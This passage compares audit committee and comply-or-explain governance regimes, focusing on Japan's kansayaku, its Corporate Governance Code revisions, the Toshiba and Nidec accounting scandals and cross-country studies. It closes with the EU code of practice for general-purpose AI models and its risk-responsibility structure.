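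Kansayaku have strong powers to investigate. Each can demand a report from any director or employee and inspect the company's operations and assets without asking the others. A director who learns that the company may suffer serious damage must tell the kansayaku without waiting to be asked. The kansayaku board has gained more control over the external auditor since 2003. It now decides which audit firm the company proposes to shareholders, and the directors need its consent to the firm's fee.

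Kansayaku have no vote on the board, so they have no part in choosing or dismissing the chief executive. Lawyers generally understand the job of kansayaku as checking whether directors act lawfully, not whether their decisions are wise, although a careless decision can itself breach a director's duty.

The three-committee structure, available since April 2003, gives outsiders more control. Besides the audit committee, the company must have a nomination committee, which chooses candidates for director, and a remuneration committee, which sets the pay of each director and executive. Outside directors hold a majority on each committee. Insiders may still dominate the full board, but the board cannot overrule the committees, according to Goto's *Recent Boardroom Reforms in Japan and the Roles of Outside/Independent Directors*.

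Japanese companies have been able to adopt an audit and supervisory committee since 2015. A company that has one can leave decisions about nominations and pay to the board. The committee may give the shareholders' meeting its opinion on the other directors' appointment and pay, so its outside members can publicly oppose management but cannot block its decisions.

A company that exchanges its kansayaku for a committee gains monitors who can vote, but it gives up two safeguards. The law does not require any committee member to work full-time, although 85% of 688 companies that had switched to an audit and supervisory committee kept at least one full-time member, according to a study that Goto cites. Committee members also have no individual right to inspect the company. The law treats individual powers as less necessary on a committee with a majority of outsiders, because managers would find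 it harder to influence its decisions. Germany moved in the opposite direction after Wirecard, when it let individual committee members question heads of department.

### Why few companies chose three committees

Gilson and Milhaupt (2004) reported in *Choice as Regulatory Reform* that 45 of about 3,000 listed companies had adopted the three-committee structure by March 2004, a year after it became available. In July 2026, 101 (2.7%) of the 3,708 companies covered by the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Appointment of Independent Directors / Establishment of Nomination and Remuneration Committees* (2026) used it.

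The audit and supervisory committee spread much faster. By January 2017, less than two years after its introduction, 687 companies had one. By July 2026, 1,764 companies had one, or 47.6% of the total, and the number with a kansayaku board had fallen to 1,843, just under half. On the Prime Market, the exchange's top tier, audit and supervisory committees already outnumber kansayaku boards.

The usual explanation for why few companies adopted the three-committee structure is that they did not want outsiders to control nominations and pay. Gilson and Milhaupt, writing after only one year, also suggested that conservative organisations tend to stay as they are unless something forces them to change. But inertia cannot be the main reason, because hundreds of companies that had ignored the structure for a decade quickly changed their boards once another structure let them keep control of nominations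 and pay.

What companies have done voluntarily also suggests they are willing to have committees with a majority of outsiders as long as the board makes the final decision. In 2026, 87.2% of Prime Market companies had a nomination committee that the law did not require, and outside directors held the majority on 95% of these committees. Such committees mostly advise the board and cannot bind it.

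The audit and supervisory committee also let companies appoint fewer outsiders. A company with a kansayaku board needs at least two outside kansayaku, plus any outside directors, while a company with an audit and supervisory committee needs only two outsiders in total. Goto cites a study of companies that had switched by April 2016, in which 70% of the outside directors on the new committees had previously been outside kansayaku. Some investors complained that companies were moving the same people into new roles without adding any outsiders.

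### One requirement in three legal forms

The government started work on reforming the Companies Act in February 2010. One of the most controversial proposals was to require every listed company to appoint at least one outside director. The definition of an outside director is looser than that of an independent director. Since the 2014 reform, it has excluded people who managed or worked for the company or its subsidiaries in the past ten years, current staff of a parent company, and close relatives of senior managers. But it still includes people from a major customer or supplier, who would not count as independent under the stock exchange's rules.

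Business lobby groups opposed the duty to appoint an outside director, and after a long debate the reformers dropped it. The 2014 reform instead required a listed company without an outside director to tell its annual shareholders' meeting why appointing one would be "inappropriate" for that company (Companies Act, Article 327-2).

This rule required a harder explanation than most comply-or-explain rules do. A company without an outside director had to argue that appointing even one would do harm, rather than just describe how it managed without one. A ministerial ordinance also barred the easiest reason, that the company already had two or more outside kansayaku. Almost any company could have given that reason, because the law required large companies with a kansayaku board to have at least two. Shareholders still judged the explanation, but the government had excluded one reason in advance,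 whereas a British company may give any reason it likes. Practitioners found a credible explanation so hard to write that some regarded the rule as, in effect, a duty to appoint an outside director. Goto, who worked on the reform part-time at the Ministry of Justice, concludes that the rule "tilts toward compliance".

In 2019 parliament amended Article 327-2 again. Since March 2021 a large listed company with a kansayaku board must have at least one outside director, and an explanation for having none is no longer enough. The change was unnecessary for the other two structures, whose committees already required at least two outside directors.

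Japan's first Corporate Governance Code, published in June 2015, recommended at least two independent directors on a comply-or-explain basis. This was more directors than the statute called for, but the code had less legal force. In 2021 the recommendation rose to one-third of the board for companies on the Prime Market. The table gives the appointment rates at each stage for the exchange's top tier, which was the First Section until 2022 and has been the Prime Market since.

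| Year | Stage | At least one outside director | Two or more independent directors | One-third or more independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Work on the reform begins | 48.5% | – | – |
| 2012 | The government's advisers settle the content | 55.4% | – | – |
| 2014 | Parliament passes the explanation rule | 74.3% | 21.5% | 6.4% |
| 2016 | The explanation rule and the Code both apply | 98.8% | 79.7% | 22.7% |
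| 2020 | Last year before the mandate | – | 95.3% | 58.7% |
| 2021 | The mandate applies | – | 97.0% | 72.8% |
| 2026 | Latest figures | – | 99.7% | 98.8% |

The 2021 mandate cannot have changed much at large companies, because almost all of them had an outside director by 2016. The statute requires an outside director but not an independent one, so a director from a major supplier is enough to satisfy it. In July 2026, 30 of the 3,708 companies on the exchange had no independent director.

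The cause of the rise before 2016 is harder to identify. The share of companies with an outside director rose 26 percentage points between 2010 and 2014, before either the explanation rule or the Code applied. Some companies were probably anticipating the law. Toyota, Nippon Steel and Canon had refused for years to appoint outside directors, but relented around the time the government's advisers settled on the explanation rule. Foreign institutions had also bought many of the shares that Japanese banks were selling, and calls for less inward-looking boards grew as foreign holdings increased.

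The appointment of a second outside director is a better test of the Code's effect, because Article 327-2 concerned only the first. The share of companies with two or more independent directors rose from 21.5% in 2014 to 79.7% in 2016. The Code, with investors pressing companies to follow it, probably explains most of that rise. It does not explain all of it, because companies that switched to an audit and supervisory committee needed two outside directors by law and could often find them among their outside kansayaku.

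Between 2014 and 2020, the share of large companies whose boards were at least one-third independent rose from 6.4% to 58.7%, although no statute required this and the Code did not yet recommend it for the whole top tier. Investor pressure is the most likely cause, though companies may also have copied one another. The share kept rising after 2021, partly because the sample changed from the First Section to the smaller Prime Market.

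It is less certain that the appointments improved companies' performance. Goto cites a study by Takuji Saito, which found that operating performance improved significantly in the three years after a company appointed its first outside director. Saito published this in 2011, so the companies had appointed these directors voluntarily. Companies that appointed one because of a rule may not have benefited in the same way.

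### From principles to prescription

The Code's drafters had different aims from the Cadbury Committee's. They wanted companies to take sensible risks and grow, and wrote that the Code did not put "excessive emphasis" on preventing scandals. The first version contained 5 general principles, 30 principles and 38 more detailed supplementary principles. Larger companies had to comply with all 73 or explain any departures.

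Most companies chose to comply. *Japan's Corporate Governance Code 2015–2021* (Buchanan) notes that by July 2016 many companies reported following at least 90% of the Code. Buchanan interviewed managers at six listed companies and found that they generally viewed the Code favourably, partly because most of it was what directors already considered good practice.

But in a survey that the economy ministry published in February 2018, 28% of 941 companies admitted that some of their actual practices differed from the Code even though they formally complied with it. The true share is probably higher, since a company has little to gain from admitting this to a ministry.

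Buchanan argues that the Code then drifted from principles towards prescription. The 2018 revision instructed companies to reduce their cross-shareholdings, the stakes that business partners hold in each other, and to set up formal procedures for appointing and dismissing the chief executive. The 2021 revision set higher standards for companies on the new Prime Market. Companies could still explain a departure, but Buchanan expected many of them to treat compliance as a condition of a prestigious listing. Only four of the 21 members of the committee responsible for revisions in 2021 represented non-financial businesses. Someone involved in the process told Buchanan that the drafting had become more detailed because companies had made so little progress on deep-rooted problems, and added, "Perhaps this shows the limits of 'comply or explain'".

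Reported compliance fell after 2018 on the points where the Code had become more specific. The largest drop at First Section companies, 27 percentage points, was for the recommendation on nomination and remuneration committees. By December 2018, only 52.1% of these companies said they complied with it.

This drop is weak evidence against prescription, because more companies set up the committees. The 2015 Code had mentioned such committees only as an example of how to involve independent directors, so a company without one could still claim to comply. The 2018 version recommended them outright. According to the Tokyo Stock Exchange, the share of First Section companies with a nomination committee then rose from 34.3% in 2018 to 49.6% a year later, and on the Prime Market it is now 92.6%. The vaguer wording had allowed compliance to be high even though few companies had committees. However,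 these numbers don't show how useful the committees are, and Buchanan may be right that badly run companies respond to detailed instructions by complying more in form but changing little else.

By contrast, the head of legal affairs at one of the smaller companies told Buchanan that the more the company studied the 2018 Code, the more it moved from complying to explaining. The chief executive saw no problem with this, since the company had few specialised staff.

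By 2025 the regulator shared part of Buchanan's concern. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Secretariat Briefing Pack* (2025), some companies and investors were complying in a "formalistic manner", and the quality of their efforts varied widely. Companies complained that the disclosure burden was overwhelming, partly because the Code overlapped with other requirements. The agency proposed to streamline the Code, mainly by reclassifying supplementary principles that were too specific for a principles-based code.

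### The revision of July 2026

The agency and the Tokyo Stock Exchange finalised the new version on 21 July 2026. The old Code had grown to 5 general principles, 31 principles and 47 supplementary principles, or 83 items (藤野 and 矢田, 2026, *コーポレートガバナンス・コード改訂の焦点*, Daiwa Institute of Research). The new one has 4 general principles and 26 principles, or 30 items. 藤野 and 矢田 counted the new items in the April draft but found no substantive changes in the final text.

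The revision abolished the category of supplementary principles. The drafters turned the most important ones into full principles, deleted others that had become routine or duplicated the law, and moved the rest into new Interpretive Guidance. A company should consult the guidance when it decides how to apply a principle, but does not have to follow the guidance or explain why it has not.

The revision cut the number of items by almost two-thirds, but it reduced the demands on companies by less. The new Principle 4.10, for example, covers the minimum share of independent directors, the higher share for companies with a controlling shareholder, and what a company should do if it thinks it needs more. The recommendation on nomination and remuneration committees, once a supplementary principle, is now part of Principle 4.7. The number of departures counted may therefore fall after the revision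 even if companies behave as before.

The Financial Services Agency's *Message to the Person in Charge at Listed Companies* (2026) says the Code is "not legally binding", but the Tokyo Stock Exchange's listing rules require companies to comply or explain. Under the exchange's *Revisions to Securities Listing Regulations* (2026), companies on the Prime and Standard Markets must comply with each of the Code's 30 items or explain why they don't. Companies on the Growth Market, which is for younger companies, must do so only for the four general principles. The first reports under the new Code are due by the end of July 2027.

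In the same message, the agency tells companies that they should sometimes explain a departure instead of complying for form's sake, and that boilerplate is inconsistent with comply or explain. It also wants tailored explanations from companies that do comply. This request resembles the British duty to explain how a company has applied the Code's principles, but it has less force. 藤野 and 矢田 point out that the exchange does not require a complying company to give an explanation every time.

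One of the new recommendations shows why regulators want more than a claim of compliance. Companies should now give shareholders the information they need before the annual meeting, for instance by filing the annual securities report, which contains the audited accounts, before the meeting. Of the companies whose financial year ended in March 2026, 88% did so. But 958 of them, by far the largest group, filed only one day before, and just 9% of all the companies filed at least a week ahead. The guidance recommends three weeks. A company that files the day before can claim to comply, although many institutional investors will have voted by then. The exchange says each company should judge for itself whether it has done enough for its shareholders, and explain if it has not, which relies on companies to volunteer their own shortcomings.

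Most of the 147 individuals and organisations that commented on the draft supported its direction. The Financial Services Agency's *Overview of the result of public consultation* also records a worry that people would mistake the shorter Code for a retreat from reform. Many respondents wanted the agency and the exchange to follow up on how companies apply it. The case for follow-up is strong because shareholders judge companies' explanations in Japan, as they do in Britain, and the agency had complained that some investors were as formalistic as the companies.

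### Toshiba and Nidec

The electronics and engineering group Toshiba adopted the three-committee structure in 2003 and had a reputation as a leader in corporate governance, according to *Taking another look at governance in light of Toshiba accounting scandal* (Omata, 2016). In July 2015 independent investigators found that Toshiba had overstated its operating profits by ¥151.8 billion since 2008. Its chief executive had known about the false figures and resigned, according to *Toshiba just lost its CEO to a huge accounting scandal* (Smith, 2015).

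The investigators traced the fraud partly to monthly meetings at which successive chief executives pressed division heads to meet unrealistic profit targets, known as the "Challenge", even when little time remained in the quarter. Many division heads saw no way to meet the targets except by improper accounting. Neither the audit committee nor the outside auditor detected this, according to Glass Lewis' *What, if anything, does Toshiba's accounting scandal tell us*.

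Toshiba's audit committee had the right structure but lacked a reliable source of information. According to the investigators' report, quoted in Business Standard's *Toshiba*, the group's internal audit division mostly advised the business units on management and rarely checked whether their accounting was appropriate. Japanese law also allowed former executives, though not current ones, to sit on the committee, where they might have to review figures they had helped to produce.

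Nidec, a maker of electric motors, had a different board structure but similar problems. In October 2025, after the company disclosed concerns about accounting at some of its subsidiaries, the Tokyo Stock Exchange placed it on "special alert" and gave it a year to improve its internal controls or risk delisting. An outside committee, which delivered its final report in April 2026, found various kinds of misconduct at several sites, including overstated profits and attempts to avoid recording expenses, according to Nidec's *Response Based on the Third-Party Committee's Investigation Results on Accounting*. In September Nidec acknowledged that excessive pressure to meet targets and a culture that discouraged people from speaking up had contributed to the false accounting.

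That month Nidec's auditor, PwC Japan, declined to give an opinion on the accounts for the year to March 2026 because it could not obtain enough evidence. Nidec then missed its 28 October target for submitting restated reports (Cheng, 2026, *Japan's Nidec reports update on restated financial reports, audit status*).

A separate committee of outside lawyers examined who was responsible. It concluded that the founder, Shigenobu Nagamori, had breached his duties by failing to report suspected irregularities to the board and the auditors, according to Claims Journal's *Nidec Suing Former Executives Over Accounting Issues* (2026). In late October Nidec announced that it would sue him and eight other former officers, two of them former kansayaku. People close to Nidec and outside experts have questioned the lawyers' findings, according to the Japanese magazine FACTA's *ニデック経営陣が276億円損害賠償訴訟！* (2026).

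The lawsuit shows that kansayaku, unlike most British audit committee members, can face serious consequences for failing in their duties. It also shows the limits of their legal powers. Nidec's kansayaku could demand reports from any employee, and directors had to warn them of serious damage without being asked. Neither rule helps much if the most powerful person in the company keeps his suspicions to himself and employees are afraid to speak.

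The two failures suggest that votes on the board and a majority of outsiders matter less for catching false accounts than a flow of information that managers do not control. Two cases cannot prove that the choice of structure makes no difference, because nobody knows how many frauds audit committees and kansayaku have prevented. Goto reports that Japanese reformers considered independent directors no better than outside kansayaku at detecting false accounts, and wanted them mainly to judge managers' performance.

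The 2021 Code recommended that internal auditors report directly to the board and the kansayaku. *The Revised Corporate Governance Code to Promote Growth Investments* (Financial Services Agency and Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2026), a note published with the new Code, reports the view that a stronger internal audit function is vital when a company replaces its kansayaku with a committee. Nidec made this change and now has an audit and supervisory committee.

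## How the four regimes compare

All four regimes require most listed companies to have an audit committee or another body that does similar work. They differ over who may sit on it, which provisions a company may depart from if it explains why, and what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | An audit committee made up entirely of independent directors, with power over the auditor and its own funding | A body that does an audit committee's work, with an independent chair and majority | An audit committee or equivalent body; governments may waive the independent majority, as Germany does | One of three monitoring bodies, and at least one outside director |
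| Can be explained | The lack of a financial expert; a director who fails only the exchange's extra independence tests | Members who are not independent, up to the legal limit; a committee of fewer than three; departures from other Code provisions | Departures from the national code | Departures from the Code, for example on the share of independent directors |
| Who judges the explanation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders; the auditor checks only that the company has given a reason | Shareholders |
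| Sanction | Delisting, after a chance to fix the defect; a false filing can break securities law | A fine or censure for a missing statement or reason | Set by national law | Special alert, then possible delisting, for poor internal controls; lawsuits against officers who breach their duties |
| Foreign companies | Covered, with exceptions for specified home-country arrangements | Same duty to report against the Code, so they can explain a home-country structure | The audit committee rule covers companies governed by a member state's law | The rules on board structure cover companies formed in Japan |

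Shareholders judge companies' explanations in all four regimes, so the American and British systems differ more in how much they allow companies to explain than in how they treat an explanation.

### The count across 52 jurisdictions

The same mixture is common elsewhere. The OECD's *Corporate Governance Factbook* (2025) compares 52 jurisdictions. A law, regulation or listing rule provides for an audit committee in 45 of them, and a code recommends one in the other seven. 83% of the jurisdictions also have a non-binding governance code, usually on a comply-or-explain basis. Only China, India and the United States rely entirely on binding rules.

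Governments decide subject by subject whether to make a rule mandatory or leave it to a code. Only 12 of the 52 jurisdictions require a nomination committee and 16 a remuneration committee, while most of the others leave these to codes. Audit committees are treated differently, plausibly because false accounts harm lenders and future investors as well as current shareholders, and only current shareholders can vote on a company's poor explanation for departing from a code.

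Seven is probably too high a count of the jurisdictions that let a company go without an audit committee if it explains why. The country table in the OECD Factbook chapter *The board of directors* lists Britain, Croatia, Luxembourg and Slovakia as relying on a code. But British rules require a body that does the committee's work, and the EU's Audit Directive applies to the other three. That leaves Switzerland, Peru and apparently Brazil, where the committee is optional and another body can do most of its work.

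The figures on independence need similar care. The table shows Germany requiring a fully independent audit committee, as the United States does, but according to a note, the OECD counts every member of a German supervisory board as independent because none of them is an executive. Under the American test, an employee on that board would need a special exception.

### Cross-country evidence

The most direct comparison of the two models is a working paper by Fauver, Hung and colleagues (2015), *Board Reforms and Firm Value*. They studied major board reforms in 41 countries between 1990 and 2012, using data on 32,656 companies. They measured firm value with Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets.

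The researchers used a difference-in-differences design. Suppose one country reforms its boards in 2003 and another does not. They take the change in company value in the first country after 2003 and subtract the change in the second over the same years. If company value would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the reform, the remainder is the reform's effect.

On average, company value rose after comply-or-explain reforms but not after binding ones. Binding reforms helped more in countries with weak legal institutions, while the benefit of comply-or-explain reforms did not clearly depend on how strong those institutions were. The overall finding that reforms raised value held up in several checks. Value did not rise before the reforms took effect, tests using made-up reform dates found no effect, and leaving out American companies did not change the conclusions.

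This evidence favors codes, but it is not conclusive, because governments often legislate after a scandal, as Congress did in 2002. A scandal can depress share prices for years, which would make a mandate look worse than it was, or prices can recover on their own, which would make it look better. The design controls for permanent differences between countries, but not for the effects of a crisis that prompted the reform. The sample contains tens of thousands of companies but only 41 countries, so a few unusual reforms could greatly affect the comparison.

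Companies also choose where to list, so a strict rule may raise the average value of the companies that remain by driving away those with weak boards, even if no company improves. The average may fall if good companies leave because they dislike the cost.

Most of the reforms that Fauver and colleagues studied dealt with both board independence and auditing, so it is also hard to isolate the effect of an audit committee. Classifying each reform as either a code or a regulation hides regimes like Britain's, which combine the two.

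Market value is also an imperfect measure of an audit committee's success. A committee that discovers false profits will cause the share price to fall but leave investors better informed. A study of audit committees would ideally compare how often companies misstate their accounts and how quickly someone finds out.

Other international studies give some support to board reform in general, but little evidence on whether codes or mandates work better. *Board Governance and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price* also uses reforms in 41 countries and finds that companies' investment afterwards followed their growth opportunities more closely, with the measured sensitivity increasing by roughly half. This suggests that the reforms changed business decisions as well as investors' mood. Homanen and Liang (2018), in *Universal Corporate Governance*, examined more than 20,000 companies in 47 countries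 and found that the link between some governance practices and company value varied widely. An average across countries can therefore be a poor guide to a rule's effect in any one of them.

### Canada: extra credit for explaining

In *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime*, Luo and Salterio (2014) scored Canadian companies on 47 recommended practices. A company got one point for adopting a practice, two for explaining an alternative that achieved the same purpose, and none for doing neither. A company that adopted every practice would score 47 out of a possible 94. Most research on comply or explain instead treats a departure as a failure.

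Luo and Salterio reasoned that a company would design and defend an alternative only if it brought a significant benefit or avoided a significant cost. Companies with higher scores had clearly higher value and slightly better returns on shareholders' equity. When Luo and Salterio used conventional scores that rewarded only adoption, these links weakened or disappeared.

The result fits the theory behind comply or explain better than most of the British evidence does. But it is a correlation, and well-run companies may write better explanations. *Does Adopting High-Standard Corporate Governance Increase Firm Value?* (Yang, 2011) gives reason for caution, because it found that the link between governance and value in Canadian data from 2004 to 2008 depended on the statistical method. The link reversed after accounting for companies choosing their own governance.

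The Canadian study also provides little evidence about audit committees. The OECD lists a fully independent audit committee as a legal requirement in Canada. Nearly compliant companies most often declined recommendations on other matters, such as an independent board chair and fully independent nomination and pay committees. If flexibility helped Canadian companies, it did so while audit committees were mandatory.

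### The Netherlands: uniformity without a mandate

*Uniformity as response to soft law* (Hooghiemstra and van Ees, 2011) found that 126 listed Dutch companies largely complied with the national code instead of using its flexibility. Hooghiemstra and van Ees suggest that the companies may have complied because they feared for their reputations, and conclude that stricter instruments may be necessary to make companies follow the spirit of codes.

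Fear may explain the high compliance, but most companies may also have found the recommendations sensible. Making the same recommendations compulsory might not help either, because if companies already follow the letter of a code without its spirit, they would have little reason to change.

The Dutch and Canadian results differ less than they appear. Fewer than 7% of the companies in Luo and Salterio's sample adopted all 47 practices, but about 45% adopted between 42 and 46. The typical Canadian company followed all but a few of the code's recommendations.

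### The case for a mandate

Defenders of mandates argue that codes are too weak to constrain companies. Wirecard's shareholders, for example, could see that it had no audit committee and still bought the shares. Under a mandate, an investor can check whether each company has a fully independent audit committee, and so compare hundreds of companies without reading hundreds of explanations. A mandate also protects shareholders who never read the annual report. It strengthens directors' position because a powerful chief executive cannot persuade the board that the company is a special case.

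The usual objection to a mandate, that one rule cannot suit every company, is weaker for audit committees than for most governance rules, because every listed company publishes accounts and has an auditor whom managers might want to influence. Grace periods and narrow exceptions can deal with many of the hard cases, as they do in the United States. Compliance can still be expensive. Fauver and colleagues cite research suggesting that the costs of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act significantly exceeded the benefits, though the Act covers much more than audit committees.

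### The case for a code

Defenders of codes say the people who run a company know its circumstances better than a legislator does. Canada, for example, has a limited supply of qualified directors, and Luo and Salterio think a mandate for fully independent nomination and pay committees would probably have cost companies more than the flexible rule did.

A code can also set a higher standard than a legislature would pass. Of the 52 jurisdictions the OECD covers, 20 have a code that recommends an independent majority on the board, while only six require at least half the board to be independent, including those that require it only for some companies. For audit committees, however, the OECD counts nine jurisdictions where binding rules require every member to be independent and only two where a code recommends it. The nine include Germany, whose members are independent only in a looser sense.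 Governments have evidently been able to legislate for strict audit committees, so this argument for codes applies better to the rest of the board.

Defenders also say that codes are quicker to revise. In Britain, for example, the FRC added the declaration on internal controls to the Code in 2024, while the government abandoned its planned audit law. But the drafters of a code can also retreat quickly, as the FRC did when it dropped most of its proposals for that revision. The OECD's figures do not show that codes change more often than laws. In 2023 and 2024, 37% of jurisdictions updated their codes and 65% amended their company or securities laws, though any small amendment to a long statute counts towards the second figure.

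### When explanations work

A code's effect beyond that of a list of suggestions depends largely on the explanations companies give for departing from it. Evidence from the four regimes suggests that these explanations are most useful when someone with the power and motive to act reads them, the rule sets a demanding test, and a false statement carries a penalty.

British investors can vote against directors but have little reason to study companies' explanations, while the FRC studies them but cannot fine a company for a weak one. Foreign investors in Japan had both power and motive, because they owned a growing share of large companies and wanted more independent boards. Government scrutiny of explanations can also be effective if companies believe that ignoring the code will lead to legislation, as the Cadbury Committee warned.

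A demanding test gives readers a standard for judging a company's explanation. Japan's former rule required companies without an outside director to explain why appointing one would be inappropriate, and it barred the easiest answer. According to the OECD, Malaysia's code calls for a company that departs from a practice to disclose an alternative that achieves the intended outcome. This is harder than giving a reason, because a company can have a good reason for a departure without having an adequate alternative. But the wording will achieve little unless someone checks whether the alternative works.

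A penalty for false statements makes a specific explanation more credible, but on its own it also gives cautious companies a reason to write boilerplate. It therefore needs to be paired with a test that vague explanations fail.

When these conditions are met, companies may give few explanations. Most large Japanese companies appointed an outside director instead of explaining why they had none, though investor pressure also played a part. That is a good result if the recommendation suits nearly every company. If many companies have sound reasons to depart from it, a good explanation should be able to pass the test, and readers should be willing to accept that explanation.

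### Committees that exist only on paper

Both models mostly regulate things that an outsider can verify, such as whether the committee exists, how many members it has and what ties they have to the company. Fauver and colleagues see this as an advantage, because compliance is easier to check for board rules than for accounting rules, which leave managers a lot of discretion. But a company can satisfy a rule about membership without giving the members good information or listening to them.

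The easiest way to comply with a mandate is to find people who meet the definition. Toshiba had the prescribed committees and still published false profits. *Has Japan’s corporate governance reform reached a turning point?* (2024) cites a study by Ishida and Kōchiyama of how Japanese companies reused outside kansayaku as outside directors between 2015 and 2017. Ishida and Kōchiyama concluded that the reforms had "a limited impact on changing the substance" of corporate governance.

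A comply-or-explain code gives companies a further reason to comply only in form, because a company with a weak committee that meets the recommendation does not have to explain anything. A company that honestly explains why it has not complied can therefore face more scrutiny than one whose committee does very little.

Rules about what the committee does are harder to satisfy on paper. A company could have to report how often the committee met the auditor without managers present, whether it disagreed with management over the accounts, and how they settled any disagreement. Most audit committees in the EU's survey had met the auditor privately once at most, which a list of members would not show. Companies can also hold meetings for show, but a false account of a meeting is easier to challenge than a claim that the committee is effective, because the auditor was there.

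## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: follow it or show another way

The EU's AI Act combines binding duties with a voluntary code of practice. Its strictest duties on model developers, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act ties this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

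CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties under Article 55. The developer must test the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against digital and physical threats. Article 53 covers general-purpose models more widely and requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Neither article requires a board committee, but a developer cannot avoid the duties they do impose by explaining why it has not complied.

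### Two ways to show compliance

The duties are broad, and the code gives the detail. After three rounds of consultation, thirteen independent experts wrote it for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with Article 55.

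A developer that does not follow the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses. The Commission's *General FAQ* asks the developer to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code's measures.

The code generally calls for developers to update the risk report on their most capable model every six months if the model's capabilities have changed. A developer outside the code that wanted to update its report once a year would have to persuade the Commission that this is enough to manage the risk. By contrast, a British company that departs from a provision of the governance code only has to give its shareholders a reason.

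| Step | British governance code | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying duty | A legal minimum, and a duty to report on compliance with the code | The Act's duties, which apply whether or not a developer signs |
| The choice | To comply or depart, provision by provision | To sign the code, sign some of its chapters, or sign nothing |
| What a company outside the standard must show | Its reasons for departing | That its own measures satisfy the law |
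| Who reads this | Shareholders, in a public annual report | The Commission, in confidence |
| If it is unconvincing | Shareholders can vote against directors or sell | The Commission can demand changes, restrict the model or impose a fine |

Following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" either, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) overstates signatories' protection when it credits them with a presumption of conformity. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out.

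Signatories also have to explain some of their choices. A developer that uses a more innovative method instead of established practice must keep a justification and give it to the AI Office on request. At least once a year after releasing a model, it must assess whether it has followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. Much as under a comply-or-explain code, the assessment must cover any failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it, although here the company wrote the standard itself.

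### Responsibility inside the company

The code's safety chapter asks signatories to allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in their safety frameworks. The table shows the arrangement the chapter suggests.

| Responsibility | The job | Who does it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A board-level committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or "suitable independent bodies" |
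| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities that create the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the people who manage the risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the company's processes are adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help "as appropriate" |

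Even signatories can allocate the four responsibilities differently if that suits their structure, though the requirement is "presumed to be fulfilled" if they adopt this arrangement. A smaller company may give oversight to a single board member.

The code separates oversight from management without clearly requiring the overseers to be independent. The committee must belong to the management body "in its supervisory function", which on a single board would normally mean the non-executive directors. But the provision sets no minimum number of independent members and lists no disqualifying ties, so a founder's business partner or a large investor's representative could apparently sit on the committee. The Audit Directive is stricter, requiring a majority of an audit committee's members to be independent unless the government has waived that requirement.

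Under the code, a company may use an independent council or board instead of a committee of directors. The SEC also recognized Japan's kansayaku as an equivalent, but the code is much looser because it gives no test of the council's independence. The AI Office could still decide that a council chosen by the chief executive is not independent, but a developer cannot tell from the provision what would qualify.

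The code separates roles most explicitly for the executive responsible for support and monitoring, who must not also run research or product development. The rule is useful because a head of research who also checked the research division's risks would be in much the same position as a finance director who chose the auditor. But the monitoring executive may still report to a chief executive who wants to release the model.

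Assurance under the code is also weaker than a financial audit. The code's provision on responsibilities requires outside assurance only where appropriate, and it does not require the oversight committee to choose the outside firm or meet it without executives present.

The code does more about the flow of information, which failed at Toshiba and Nidec. It says people responsible for risk should get enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Signatories also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code lists signs of such a culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities.

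The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these provisions, focuses on the four responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It also provides a detailed checklist, based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries.

### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) now lists 21 that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the list does not show whether any have done so. The list does not include the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

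Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in a post quoted by the legal site Mondaq that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Kroet reports that Meta also thought the code would restrict innovation.

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. It had complained that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It therefore has to show the Commission by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

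Signing only part of the code was controversial even before xAI did it. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covers the Act, warned in an interview for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025) that if companies could choose among the commitments, all the main developers might reject the same part and make it meaningless. That has not happened to the safety chapter, which every large American developer on the Commission's list has accepted.

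### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. During the first year, the European Commission could not impose fines, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith.

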